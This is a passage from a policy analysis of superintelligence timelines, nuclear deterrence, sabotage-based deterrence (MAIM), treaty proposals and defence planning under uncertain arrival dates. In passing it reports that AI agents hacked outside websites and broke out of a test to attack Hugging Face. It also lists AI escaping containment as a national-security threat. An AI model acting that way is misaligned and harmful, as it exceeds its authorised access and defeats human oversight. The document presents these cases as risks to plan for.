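Geist and Lohn then set superintelligence aside. They reasoned that a benevolent one would prevent nuclear war and a hostile one could kill everyone in many other ways, so nuclear strategy would hardly matter. This leaves out the case that should worry defence planners most, in which one government controls a superintelligence and its rivals still have nuclear weapons. The workshops also took place before modern language models, and the groups reflect the opinions of about fifty invited people. The study is still valuable on AI short of superintelligence, especially its main finding that a system that works only partly may be enough to frighten a rival.

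### Will deterrence hold?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. An attacker has to solve all the problems above at once, without a full rehearsal, while the defender has to preserve only a few weapons. The attacker's leader would also have to believe the result. Lalwani asks whether a president would launch a nuclear attack because an AI system had supposedly located every Chinese weapon. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

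Pimpale replies that these problems have protected deterrence because they were too expensive to solve, and that AI could make solving them cheap. The lagging country could build more missiles, but a rival with much better AI might counter each one for less than it cost to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further and argues that automated military research could put one state years, or even centuries, ahead of its rivals.

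Both sides are partly right because they assume different rates of change. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves say that what matters is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. In a gradual race, the defender has years to deploy cheap nets and decoys. If superintelligence arrives soon after a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as the shortest forecasts suggest, most states would still be planning their first response. However, new factories, satellites and ocean sensors would take time to build and be visible to rivals. Analysis of existing satellite images could improve almost overnight in a secret computer centre, so it is the more likely source of a sudden advantage.

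On this evidence, AI advice and cyberattacks are already a risk. Better tracking of mobile launchers could become one within a few years, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. Reliable detection of whole submarine fleets, or a missile defence that could stop an attack by a major nuclear power, seems unlikely before the mid-2030s even if AI advances quickly. At ordinary rates of progress, both could remain out of reach past 2040. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least another 20 years. These dates are judgements, and they would be wrong if a superintelligence found a physical method of detection that is unknown today.

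There is very little forecasting evidence to compare them with. On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* In late October 2025, the forecast stood at 30%, based on 34 forecasters. A few of them changing their minds could move that figure noticeably, and it predates METR's report on Anthropic by a year. The result would also be hard to observe, because deterrence can weaken without anyone attacking.

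The 30% is also conditional on AGI. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance that it arrives by then and deterrence lapses within five years of its arrival is about 15%. On a related Metaculus question, forecasters put the chance of a third world war within five years of AGI at 8%, so they apparently did not think that the end of deterrence would usually lead to one. Planners can take the 30% as a sign that some informed people consider the danger serious, but not as a basis for choosing between two submarine programmes.

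### The danger of expecting deterrence to fail

A state decides whether to attack according to what it believes, so deterrence can become dangerous before any technology works. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state must expect to gain before a first strike seems worthwhile:

gain needed = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of acting. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. The attacker then needs a gain of 9,100 if the chance of success is 10%, 1,020 if it is 50%, and about 122 if it is 90%. An AI system that wrongly persuades a leader that the chance is 90% changes the leader's calculation as much as one that actually raises it to 90%.

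The formula assigns no loss to waiting, but a state that expects its rival to disarm or dominate it later also stands to lose by waiting. If that loss is 100 in the same example, the gain needed at a 90% chance of success falls from about 122 to 11. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a state that expects a rival's AI advantage to grow slowly has time to respond, while one that expects a sudden, decisive advantage has a reason to attack first or to sabotage the rival's AI projects.

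Most governments would probably try to protect their weapons before considering an attack, but that can be dangerous too. They might build more warheads, drive launchers faster, or give local crews more authority to fire. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that as all nuclear powers become more worried about a first strike, they may also act on weaker evidence that one has begun. Each of these steps makes an accident or a false alarm more likely to start a war. Rivals may also mistake them for preparations to attack.

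Older technology has already led Russia to change its nuclear forces, and the United States didn't need a working first-strike capability for this to happen. Russia feared that American missile defences and precise weapons would leave it unable to retaliate, so it began work on the torpedo now called Poseidon. Geist and Lohn write that Russian planners probably intended it as a last means of retaliation, but many in the West saw it as a doomsday weapon. Russia also returned to large missiles in fixed silos, which it may have to launch during an attack because they might not survive one.

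Governments can reduce this danger without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that officials avoid describing AI as a decisive wonder weapon and keep crisis communications open. Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep short-range weapons away from mobile launchers. Other states could verify compliance with these agreements more easily than with a promise about software.

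## Rivalry, sabotage and agreements before superintelligence arrives

A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence soon may decide to stop it first, so a short timeline can raise the risk of conflict before any superintelligence exists. Strategists call an attack with this motive preventive. The attacker expects to be much weaker later and would rather fight now, even though it doesn't think an assault is about to begin.

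*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that people considered preventive attacks on rivals early in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and both rivals later built nuclear arsenals, so fear of a rising rival is evidently not enough on its own to prompt an attack.

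### Conditions for a preventive attack

A preventive attack makes sense to a government only if it believes several things at once:

- The rival's advantage will be large and lasting, with no chance of catching up later.
- Nobody could hold the rival to a promise not to abuse that advantage.
- An attack would delay the rival for long enough to matter.
- The attack and any retaliation would cost less than waiting.

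China's leaders probably don't believe the first of these now. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to start a war over a temporary lead. It might also prefer stealing a rival's model, which narrows the gap, to sabotage, which only slows the rival down.

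Automated AI research could change that calculation. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of AI development into one. A six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and the country behind might conclude that it could never catch up.

The length of the delay matters as much as whether the attack succeeds. Suppose China is one year behind and can set the American programme back by eighteen months. The attack puts China ahead if the United States is two years from superintelligence, but with fourteen years to go, the Americans have more than a decade to rebuild, move their chips somewhere safer and retaliate.

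A fourteen-year timeline therefore weakens the case for attacking now, but it also leaves more years for something to go wrong. If a tense two-year race carried a 10% chance of a serious attack each year, the total risk would be 19%. If a calmer rivalry carried a 2% chance each year, the total risk would reach about 25% after fourteen years. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a long timeline is safer only if governments use the time to lower the yearly risk.

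Leaders may also react to the early part of a forecast more than to its median. If the yearly chance is constant, as assumed earlier, a forecast with a median fourteen years away gives a 9% chance of superintelligence within two years. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would end its independence might not consider 9% small. Its estimate could also change suddenly, as the AI Futures Project's did in November.

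### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project before it finishes, so it has little reason to try.

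If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the argument goes, the others will be at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including countries that took no part in the race. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the project. They also have the means, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, and no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in or sabotage it during construction.

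The authors describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete its code.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
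5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical strikes on a rival's AI projects will probably be unnecessary, because states can sabotage them with cyberattacks. Training runs are so unpredictable that a developer may not notice that someone has tampered with one. The paper recommends that states get better at such cyberattacks, to avoid the need for missiles, and build data centres far from cities in case missile strikes happen anyway.

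*Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". The behaviour of AI companies suggests otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic talk openly about automating AI research, and neither acts as if it expects a foreign government to intervene. Covert sabotage may be under way, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. The United States and China have many of the tools that MAIM requires, but they don't appear to have made the threats that would turn those tools into a deterrent.

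### What rivals could see, and when they would act

MAIM works only if a state can tell that its rival is getting close to superintelligence. Satellites can find data centres, but by METR's estimate Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. An analyst who tracked every new data centre could have missed the change. METR's staff had access to internal data and still disagreed about what it showed.

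Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply the missing information. They write that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to get into most companies. But spies who read employees' messages learn what the employees believe. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains far larger than the company's overall speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service could easily report the more alarming number.

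States would also have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. In practice, companies move from one to the other gradually. In August 2026, AI already did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research and development. A state that waited for 100% might act too late, while one that attacked at 26% would start a conflict over a company's ordinary product development. And since any worried rival could sabotage a project, the most nervous government would in effect set the threshold for everyone.

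The paper proposes inspections as a solution. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's data centres, and would then have less need to spy or to attack sites that only serve customers. An AI system might examine code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous new model. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative. Even if the technology worked, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as dangerous.

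### Whether sabotage would escalate

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. But the quietest methods do little to deter. If the target never discovers the sabotage, it blames bad luck and starts another training run. If the target does discover it, it must guess whether the intruders stopped at the AI project or also entered its power grid and military networks.

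AI agents that act on their own make that guess harder. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar incident between them was not deliberate. Convincing the other side would be harder still under MAIM, because each would already expect the other to attack its data centres.

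Sabotage might not cause much delay either. Destroying a data centre leaves the researchers and their methods intact. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals in early 2026, so a foreign attacker would have to disable several companies to delay the United States by more than that. If better software later allowed developers to train powerful systems on fewer chips, the attacker would have to find smaller sites too.

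The stand-off is meant to give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that wants the benefits of better AI has to reassure its rivals first. It isn't meant to last for decades. If superintelligence is fourteen years away, sabotage alone is unlikely to keep the situation stable that long, and an agreement would eventually have to replace it.

### MIRI's agreement to halt development

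Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, want governments to go straight to an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up within a couple of years.

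The coalition would limit the computation in each training run, because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that governments can track. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to complete a run of each size, assuming each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

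| Total operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

Someone with a small, legal set of chips could therefore do an unapproved training run quite quickly, but would need about two years to reach the size that the coalition bans. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban allows. People could still use existing AI models.

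Verification would begin with police and intelligence agencies using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find existing chips. The coalition would then track new chips from the factory onwards and check whether chips at monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

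Better algorithms are the hardest part to control, because a government can count chips but would struggle to find out what a few dozen researchers were working on with small computers. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every year, after seven years a run at the legal limit will achieve as much as one 128 times larger does today. The coalition would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

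Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that people would go without some useful AI. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a moratorium. Armed forces want AI that can hack and act autonomously, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They mainly criticize voluntary halts without verification, while MIRI's draft treaty provides for far more inspection. Their criticism still helps explain why neither government is proposing such a treaty.

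A later date for superintelligence would give diplomats more time to negotiate, but Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes monitoring harder, because chips could spread to more places and more companies could learn to make them. By the mid-2030s, governments might be unable to verify an agreement even if they were ready to sign one.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development rather than halt it. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it the same day. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 is a policy choice.

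Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview recorded in late July, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast:

- Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving at closer to its historical pace.
- Companies publish how they train their most advanced models, while their customers' conversations stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead.
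- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since it began.

Governments would need that last power because chips accumulate during a slowdown. If the world's computing power doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in under seven years, and a race that resumed then would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Like MAIM, Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centres, but both sides would agree in advance on when and how to carry it out.

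The scenario is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. AI matches top human experts in the mid-2030s and stops there while researchers use vast numbers of AI systems to help them learn how to make a superintelligence safe. Governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. The pause can continue beyond 2040 if the safety problem is still unsolved.

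Kokotajlo thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. He argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But once the open projects stop at expert level, a secret project would only have to keep going to overtake them, and it could start from their published methods. If total computing power had grown a hundredfold by then, a hidden 1% would equal all the computing power in use when the deal began.

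Politics is a bigger obstacle. Plan A gives only a 5 to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted it, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse. One reader in *ai 2040 plan a thread*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians.

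Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects the American regulation to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. In the scenario discussed in the interview, an American president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, but the project now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. The feedback loop that Plan A is supposed to prevent could already be under way by the time a president acted.

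### Where governments stood in early December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI accidents, but not a slowdown. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of incident alerts and that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion.

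On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would continue their dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China confirmed this the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name therefore doesn't mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence.

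A working channel could help in the situation LaRoche described, in which one country has to explain that its AI agents acted without orders. But officials still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which ones to report to each other.

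Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included the agreement. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would check compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, but neither side seems to have announced any results.

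In the United States, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and has no legal force.

Trump opposes stronger measures. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That will be difficult to reconcile with Trump's position.

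Some American politicians do want to stop developing more advanced AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence in response to an essay published on 22 November by Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal. He wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and urged AI researchers to leave the "default path".

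The United States has restricted Chinese organisations' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry called this an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. Such restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they could also persuade Chinese leaders that they will never catch up, which is one of the conditions for a preventive attack.

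Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the current relationship may not allow much more than September's modest results. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a new tariff dispute could interrupt it.

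## What a plan should do with a spread of dates

Governments have to prepare for superintelligence without knowing whether it is two years away or thirty, and they have no agreement that would slow it down. They could plan for the median date or the earliest date with a serious probability, or choose measures that would be useful whenever superintelligence arrived. The best approach depends on how long a measure takes to put in place, since setting up a hotline takes months and building a new class of submarine takes well over a decade.

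### Planning for the median date

A median gives officials a single year to put in a budget. A defence ministry that took the fourteen-year estimate as its median would aim to have protective measures working by the end of 2040, and would be as likely to finish too late as too early.

That target makes sense only if finishing a year late does as much harm as finishing a year early. A ministry that finishes early pays to run a defence it doesn't need yet, but one that finishes late might have no working deterrent. If each year late costs *k* times as much as each year early, the ministry keeps its expected cost lowest by aiming for the date at which:

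chance that superintelligence has arrived = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Shops use the same kind of rule to decide how much stock to order. The table below applies the rule to two spreads of dates, both with a median of fourteen years. The first has a constant yearly chance, as in earlier examples. The second is lognormal, which here means the yearly chance starts near zero and rises over the first decade. Its width (a sigma of 0.8) puts about two-thirds of the probability between 6 and 31 years from now.

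| Harm from a year late, compared with a year early | Date to aim for | With a constant yearly chance | With a lognormal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Median | End of 2040 | End of 2040 |
| 3 times as much | 25% date | Autumn 2032 | Early 2035 |
| 9 times as much | 10% date | Early 2029 | End of 2031 |

The median date suits purchases such as computers, which go out of date if the ministry buys them too soon. It is a poor target for protecting nuclear forces, because most officials would think a year's delay worse than a year of unnecessary expense.

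The rule also assumes that the harm grows steadily with each year of delay. But some measures lose all their value if they are late, such as an agreement to share power that rivals would have to sign before either had superintelligence. For these, a ministry can instead compare the yearly cost of being ready with the expected loss it would prevent that year. If the chance of superintelligence arriving is constant at just under 5% a year, being ready is worth the money when it would prevent a loss of more than about 21 times its yearly cost.

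### Planning for the 10% date

Greg Colbourn, who wants a global treaty banning superintelligence, argues in *AI Risk timelines* (2026) that forecasters should lead with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. He thinks governments should treat that date as their deadline for preventing a catastrophe. If astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, he says, humanity would do far more than it is doing about AI.

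Colbourn put the 10% date in 2026. He relied on a forecast that combined Metaculus with two prediction markets. Its 80% range began in 2027, which left about a 10% chance of an earlier date. He accepted that the right year might be 2027 but thought this made the problem only slightly less urgent.

By the rule above, the 10% date is the right target for someone who thinks being late is nine times as harmful as being early. People who expect extinction could defend a much higher ratio, which makes 10% look arbitrary. But if the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the median is fourteen years away, the 1% date is less than three months away, and no government could do much by then.

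Forecasters may agree more about early dates than about the median, which gives early dates a practical advantage. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts for an Automated Coder, the three 10% dates fell within five months of each other, while the medians were about two years apart. The fourteen-year estimate lacks this advantage because nobody knows its spread, so its 10% date could be early 2029, the end of 2031 or some other date.

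One reader of Colbourn's post objected that he had chosen the wrong milestone. The forecasts he cited drew on Metaculus questions that define AGI by a short list of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. A company could train one system for those tests without making it dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system able to pass them all could do many other things, including AI research, and that superintelligence would soon follow. The reader suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, as the AI Futures Project does with its superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone. That milestone would give governments a better deadline because it is much closer to the event Colbourn fears.

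Planning for the 10% date also produces many false alarms. Most researchers don't think AGI arrived in 2026, but that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. If the chance were 10% every year, the probability of five years without AGI would be 59%, so a forecaster who was exactly right would probably give five false alarms in a row. Many officials would have stopped listening by then. One reader already put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000 and compared the post to fringe beliefs about UFOs.

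Acting on a false alarm can do harm beyond lost credibility. A ministry may cut maintenance or training to pay for emergency measures. If it moved nuclear launchers or began sabotaging foreign data centres because superintelligence might arrive next year, it could start a war even if superintelligence was still decades away. The 10% date is therefore a good deadline for contingency plans and better computer security, which cost little and threaten nobody, but putting forces on alert because of it would be dangerous.

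### Measures that would be useful at any date

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems that AGI would create for national security, without forecasting when it would arrive. According to RAND, they made only one prediction, which was that the consequences would be so profound that the US government should start preparing now. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might:

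- give one country a sudden, decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences at a stroke
- change the balance of power more broadly, for example by helping forces that search at the expense of forces that hide
- act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons
- act independently, perhaps after breaking out of the computers that contain it
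- cause instability as countries and companies race to build it

Events have since supported the decision to plan around problems instead of dates. Sixteen months after Mitre's testimony, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, although most researchers did not think AGI had arrived. If a government had waited until its forecast date for AGI to prepare for independent AI, it would have been unprepared for such an attack.

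NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk in which Mitre emphasised that solving one of these problems can make another worse. He gave RAND two examples. A crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project, might keep the United States ahead but also spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the risk of AI escaping control but might let China or another country take the lead. Mitre therefore wants a strategy that takes account of all five problems without concentrating too heavily on any one.

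He recommended to the Senate that officials learn what current AI can do, that military staff experiment with the best models, and that the government write plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or an unexpected Chinese breakthrough. All three steps would help whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2047. Mitre and Predd add in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces whether or not companies reach AGI soon.

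However, measures that have some value whenever superintelligence arrives are often too modest for the worst case. A contingency plan can list whom to call if an AI system escapes, but it can't give those people a way to stop it. A ministry also can't decide what to fund first by asking which programmes are useful at every date, because the supporters of nearly any programme can claim that theirs is.

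Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test in thezvi. A plan is not good if it assumes that the world has until after 2027, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. This rules out both waiting for 2040 and spending everything on a single year of emergency measures.

The first half of the test may be impossible to pass. Mowshowitz writes that he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. He concludes that the world needs more time, so the test supports delaying superintelligence more than it helps a ministry choose among defences. The test is also too strict for individual projects. No new submarine could be ready in 2027, but a country might badly need one if superintelligence were still decades away.

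A ministry can still apply the test to its whole programme. Some measures should work within a year, and the rest should be worth having if nothing dramatic happens for decades. The test doesn't determine how to divide the money between the two groups, because that depends on the probabilities.

### Acting before a window closes

A government might also decide to prepare for very little, reasoning that a superintelligence under human control could solve the remaining problems better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, accepts this argument for some problems. For example, if AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, extra spending on searching for drugs without AI will make little lasting difference.

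But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some opportunities will disappear before superintelligence can help. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and early rules can stay in place for a long time. The most recent significant international agreement on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, and faster computers would not necessarily make governments agree sooner. Officials need time to learn about AI. Elections and appointments from years earlier will determine who is in office when superintelligence arrives.

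Rivals may also be able to agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China agree that the Americans have an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, and that the winner could take everything. Each country values a share of power at the square root of its size, because the first part, which secures its survival, matters most. The United States would then prefer any guaranteed share above 64% to the gamble, and China would prefer any above 4%, so a guaranteed 80–20 split would leave both better off. But once the United States had superintelligence, it would have no selfish reason to accept less than 100%.

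Leaders may also run out of time for careful decisions. If AI made events move ten times as fast, a crisis as long as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American government had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

These arguments depend on very fast change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform society, governments have longer to learn before they commit themselves. A sixty-year rule does lasting harm if its drafters misunderstood the technology. Review dates would reduce that danger, though they would also give a stronger country a chance to leave. An agreement to share power also needs a means of enforcement, which Forethought acknowledges would be very hard to create.

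A safer use of the argument is to prepare now and agree in advance on the event that will trigger action. Forethought suggests the point at which AI has automated 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. With a trigger like this, a government doesn't have to choose a date. But someone with access to the companies would have to measure it, and even after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff disagreed about what the company's internal data showed. The trigger also has to come early enough for the response to work, so it suits responses that take weeks better than ones that take years.

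### The odds over three, five and ten years

The table below gives the chance of superintelligence under different assumptions. It is arithmetic, not a forecast. For a constant yearly chance, the formula is:

chance of arrival within *t* years = 1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ median)

The last row gives the chance of nuclear war if it is 1% every year, which is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Assumption | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 14 years | 24 years |
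|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, 3-year median, constant chance | 50% | 69% | 90% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Superintelligence, 14-year median, constant chance | 14% | 22% | 39% | 50% | 70% |
| Superintelligence, 14-year median, lognormal | 3% | 10% | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| Superintelligence, 24-year median, constant chance | 8% | 13% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Nuclear war, 1% a year | 3% | 5% | 10% | 13% | 21% |

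Two forecasters can agree on a median of fourteen years until superintelligence arrives, yet one can give a 14% chance that it arrives within three years and the other 3%. Their chances for arrival within ten years are nearly the same. The shape of the spread therefore matters a lot for emergency measures but very little for shipbuilding.

Suppose an emergency measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived within three years. The measure is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is above 5%. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the measure is worth buying even when the median arrival date is 24 years away, but under the lognormal spread it is not worth buying when the median is 14 years away.

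But few planners should be certain enough of the lognormal spread to reject the measure. A planner who gave the three-year median a 10% chance of being right, and the lognormal spread 90%, would put the chance of superintelligence within three years at about 7%. After METR's report on Anthropic, it would be hard to justify giving the shortest forecasts less than 10% weight.

If superintelligence doesn't arrive in the next few years, a planner should give the shortest forecast less weight but not dismiss it. If she began by giving equal weight to the three forecasts that assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, she would see a 24% chance of arrival within three years. If superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2029, she should cut the weight on the shortest forecast from 33% to 22%.

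### Nuclear war in the meantime

With the lognormal spread and an assumed 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, nuclear war is about as likely as superintelligence over the next three years. But superintelligence need not be a catastrophe, so a planner also has to estimate how likely its arrival is to lead to one. On a constant-chance forecast with a three-year median, that likelihood would have to be about 5% for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to match that of nuclear war. It would have to be about 21% with a 14-year median and 35% with a 24-year median.

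If the arrival of superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, AI is therefore about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe next year on the shortest timeline, and about half as likely on the fourteen-year timeline. This comparison doesn't account for the number of deaths. Human extinction would be worse than a nuclear war that most people survived, so a planner could still give AI priority on the longer timeline.

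Longer timelines also leave more years in which a nuclear war could start. If the two risks are independent, the chance that nuclear war comes before superintelligence is about 4% if the median estimate for superintelligence is three years away, 17% if it is 14 years away and 26% if it is 24 years away. A government that expects superintelligence later should worry more about the nuclear weapons it already faces.

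All of this depends on the 1% annual chance of nuclear war. At 0.1% a year, the chance over fourteen years is 1.4%, and at 3% it is 35%. For a rough comparison, Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance of a third world war within five years of AGI, or about 1.7% a year. That figure includes wars without nuclear weapons and applies only after AGI arrives, so it can't confirm or refute the 1%.

The two risks are not really independent either, because fear of a rival's superintelligence could make nuclear war more likely in the years before it arrived. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war rose from 1% to 3% in the last three of those years. If superintelligence arrived after fourteen years, the total chance of nuclear war before then would be 18% instead of 13%. If it arrived after three years, the chance would be 9% instead of 3%. A short timeline leaves fewer years for a war to start, but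 it could make each of those years much more dangerous.

A nuclear war could also delay superintelligence by many years by destroying chip factories and power stations. Because each risk affects the other, adding up separate estimates for nuclear war and AI will miss some of the danger and may count some of it twice.

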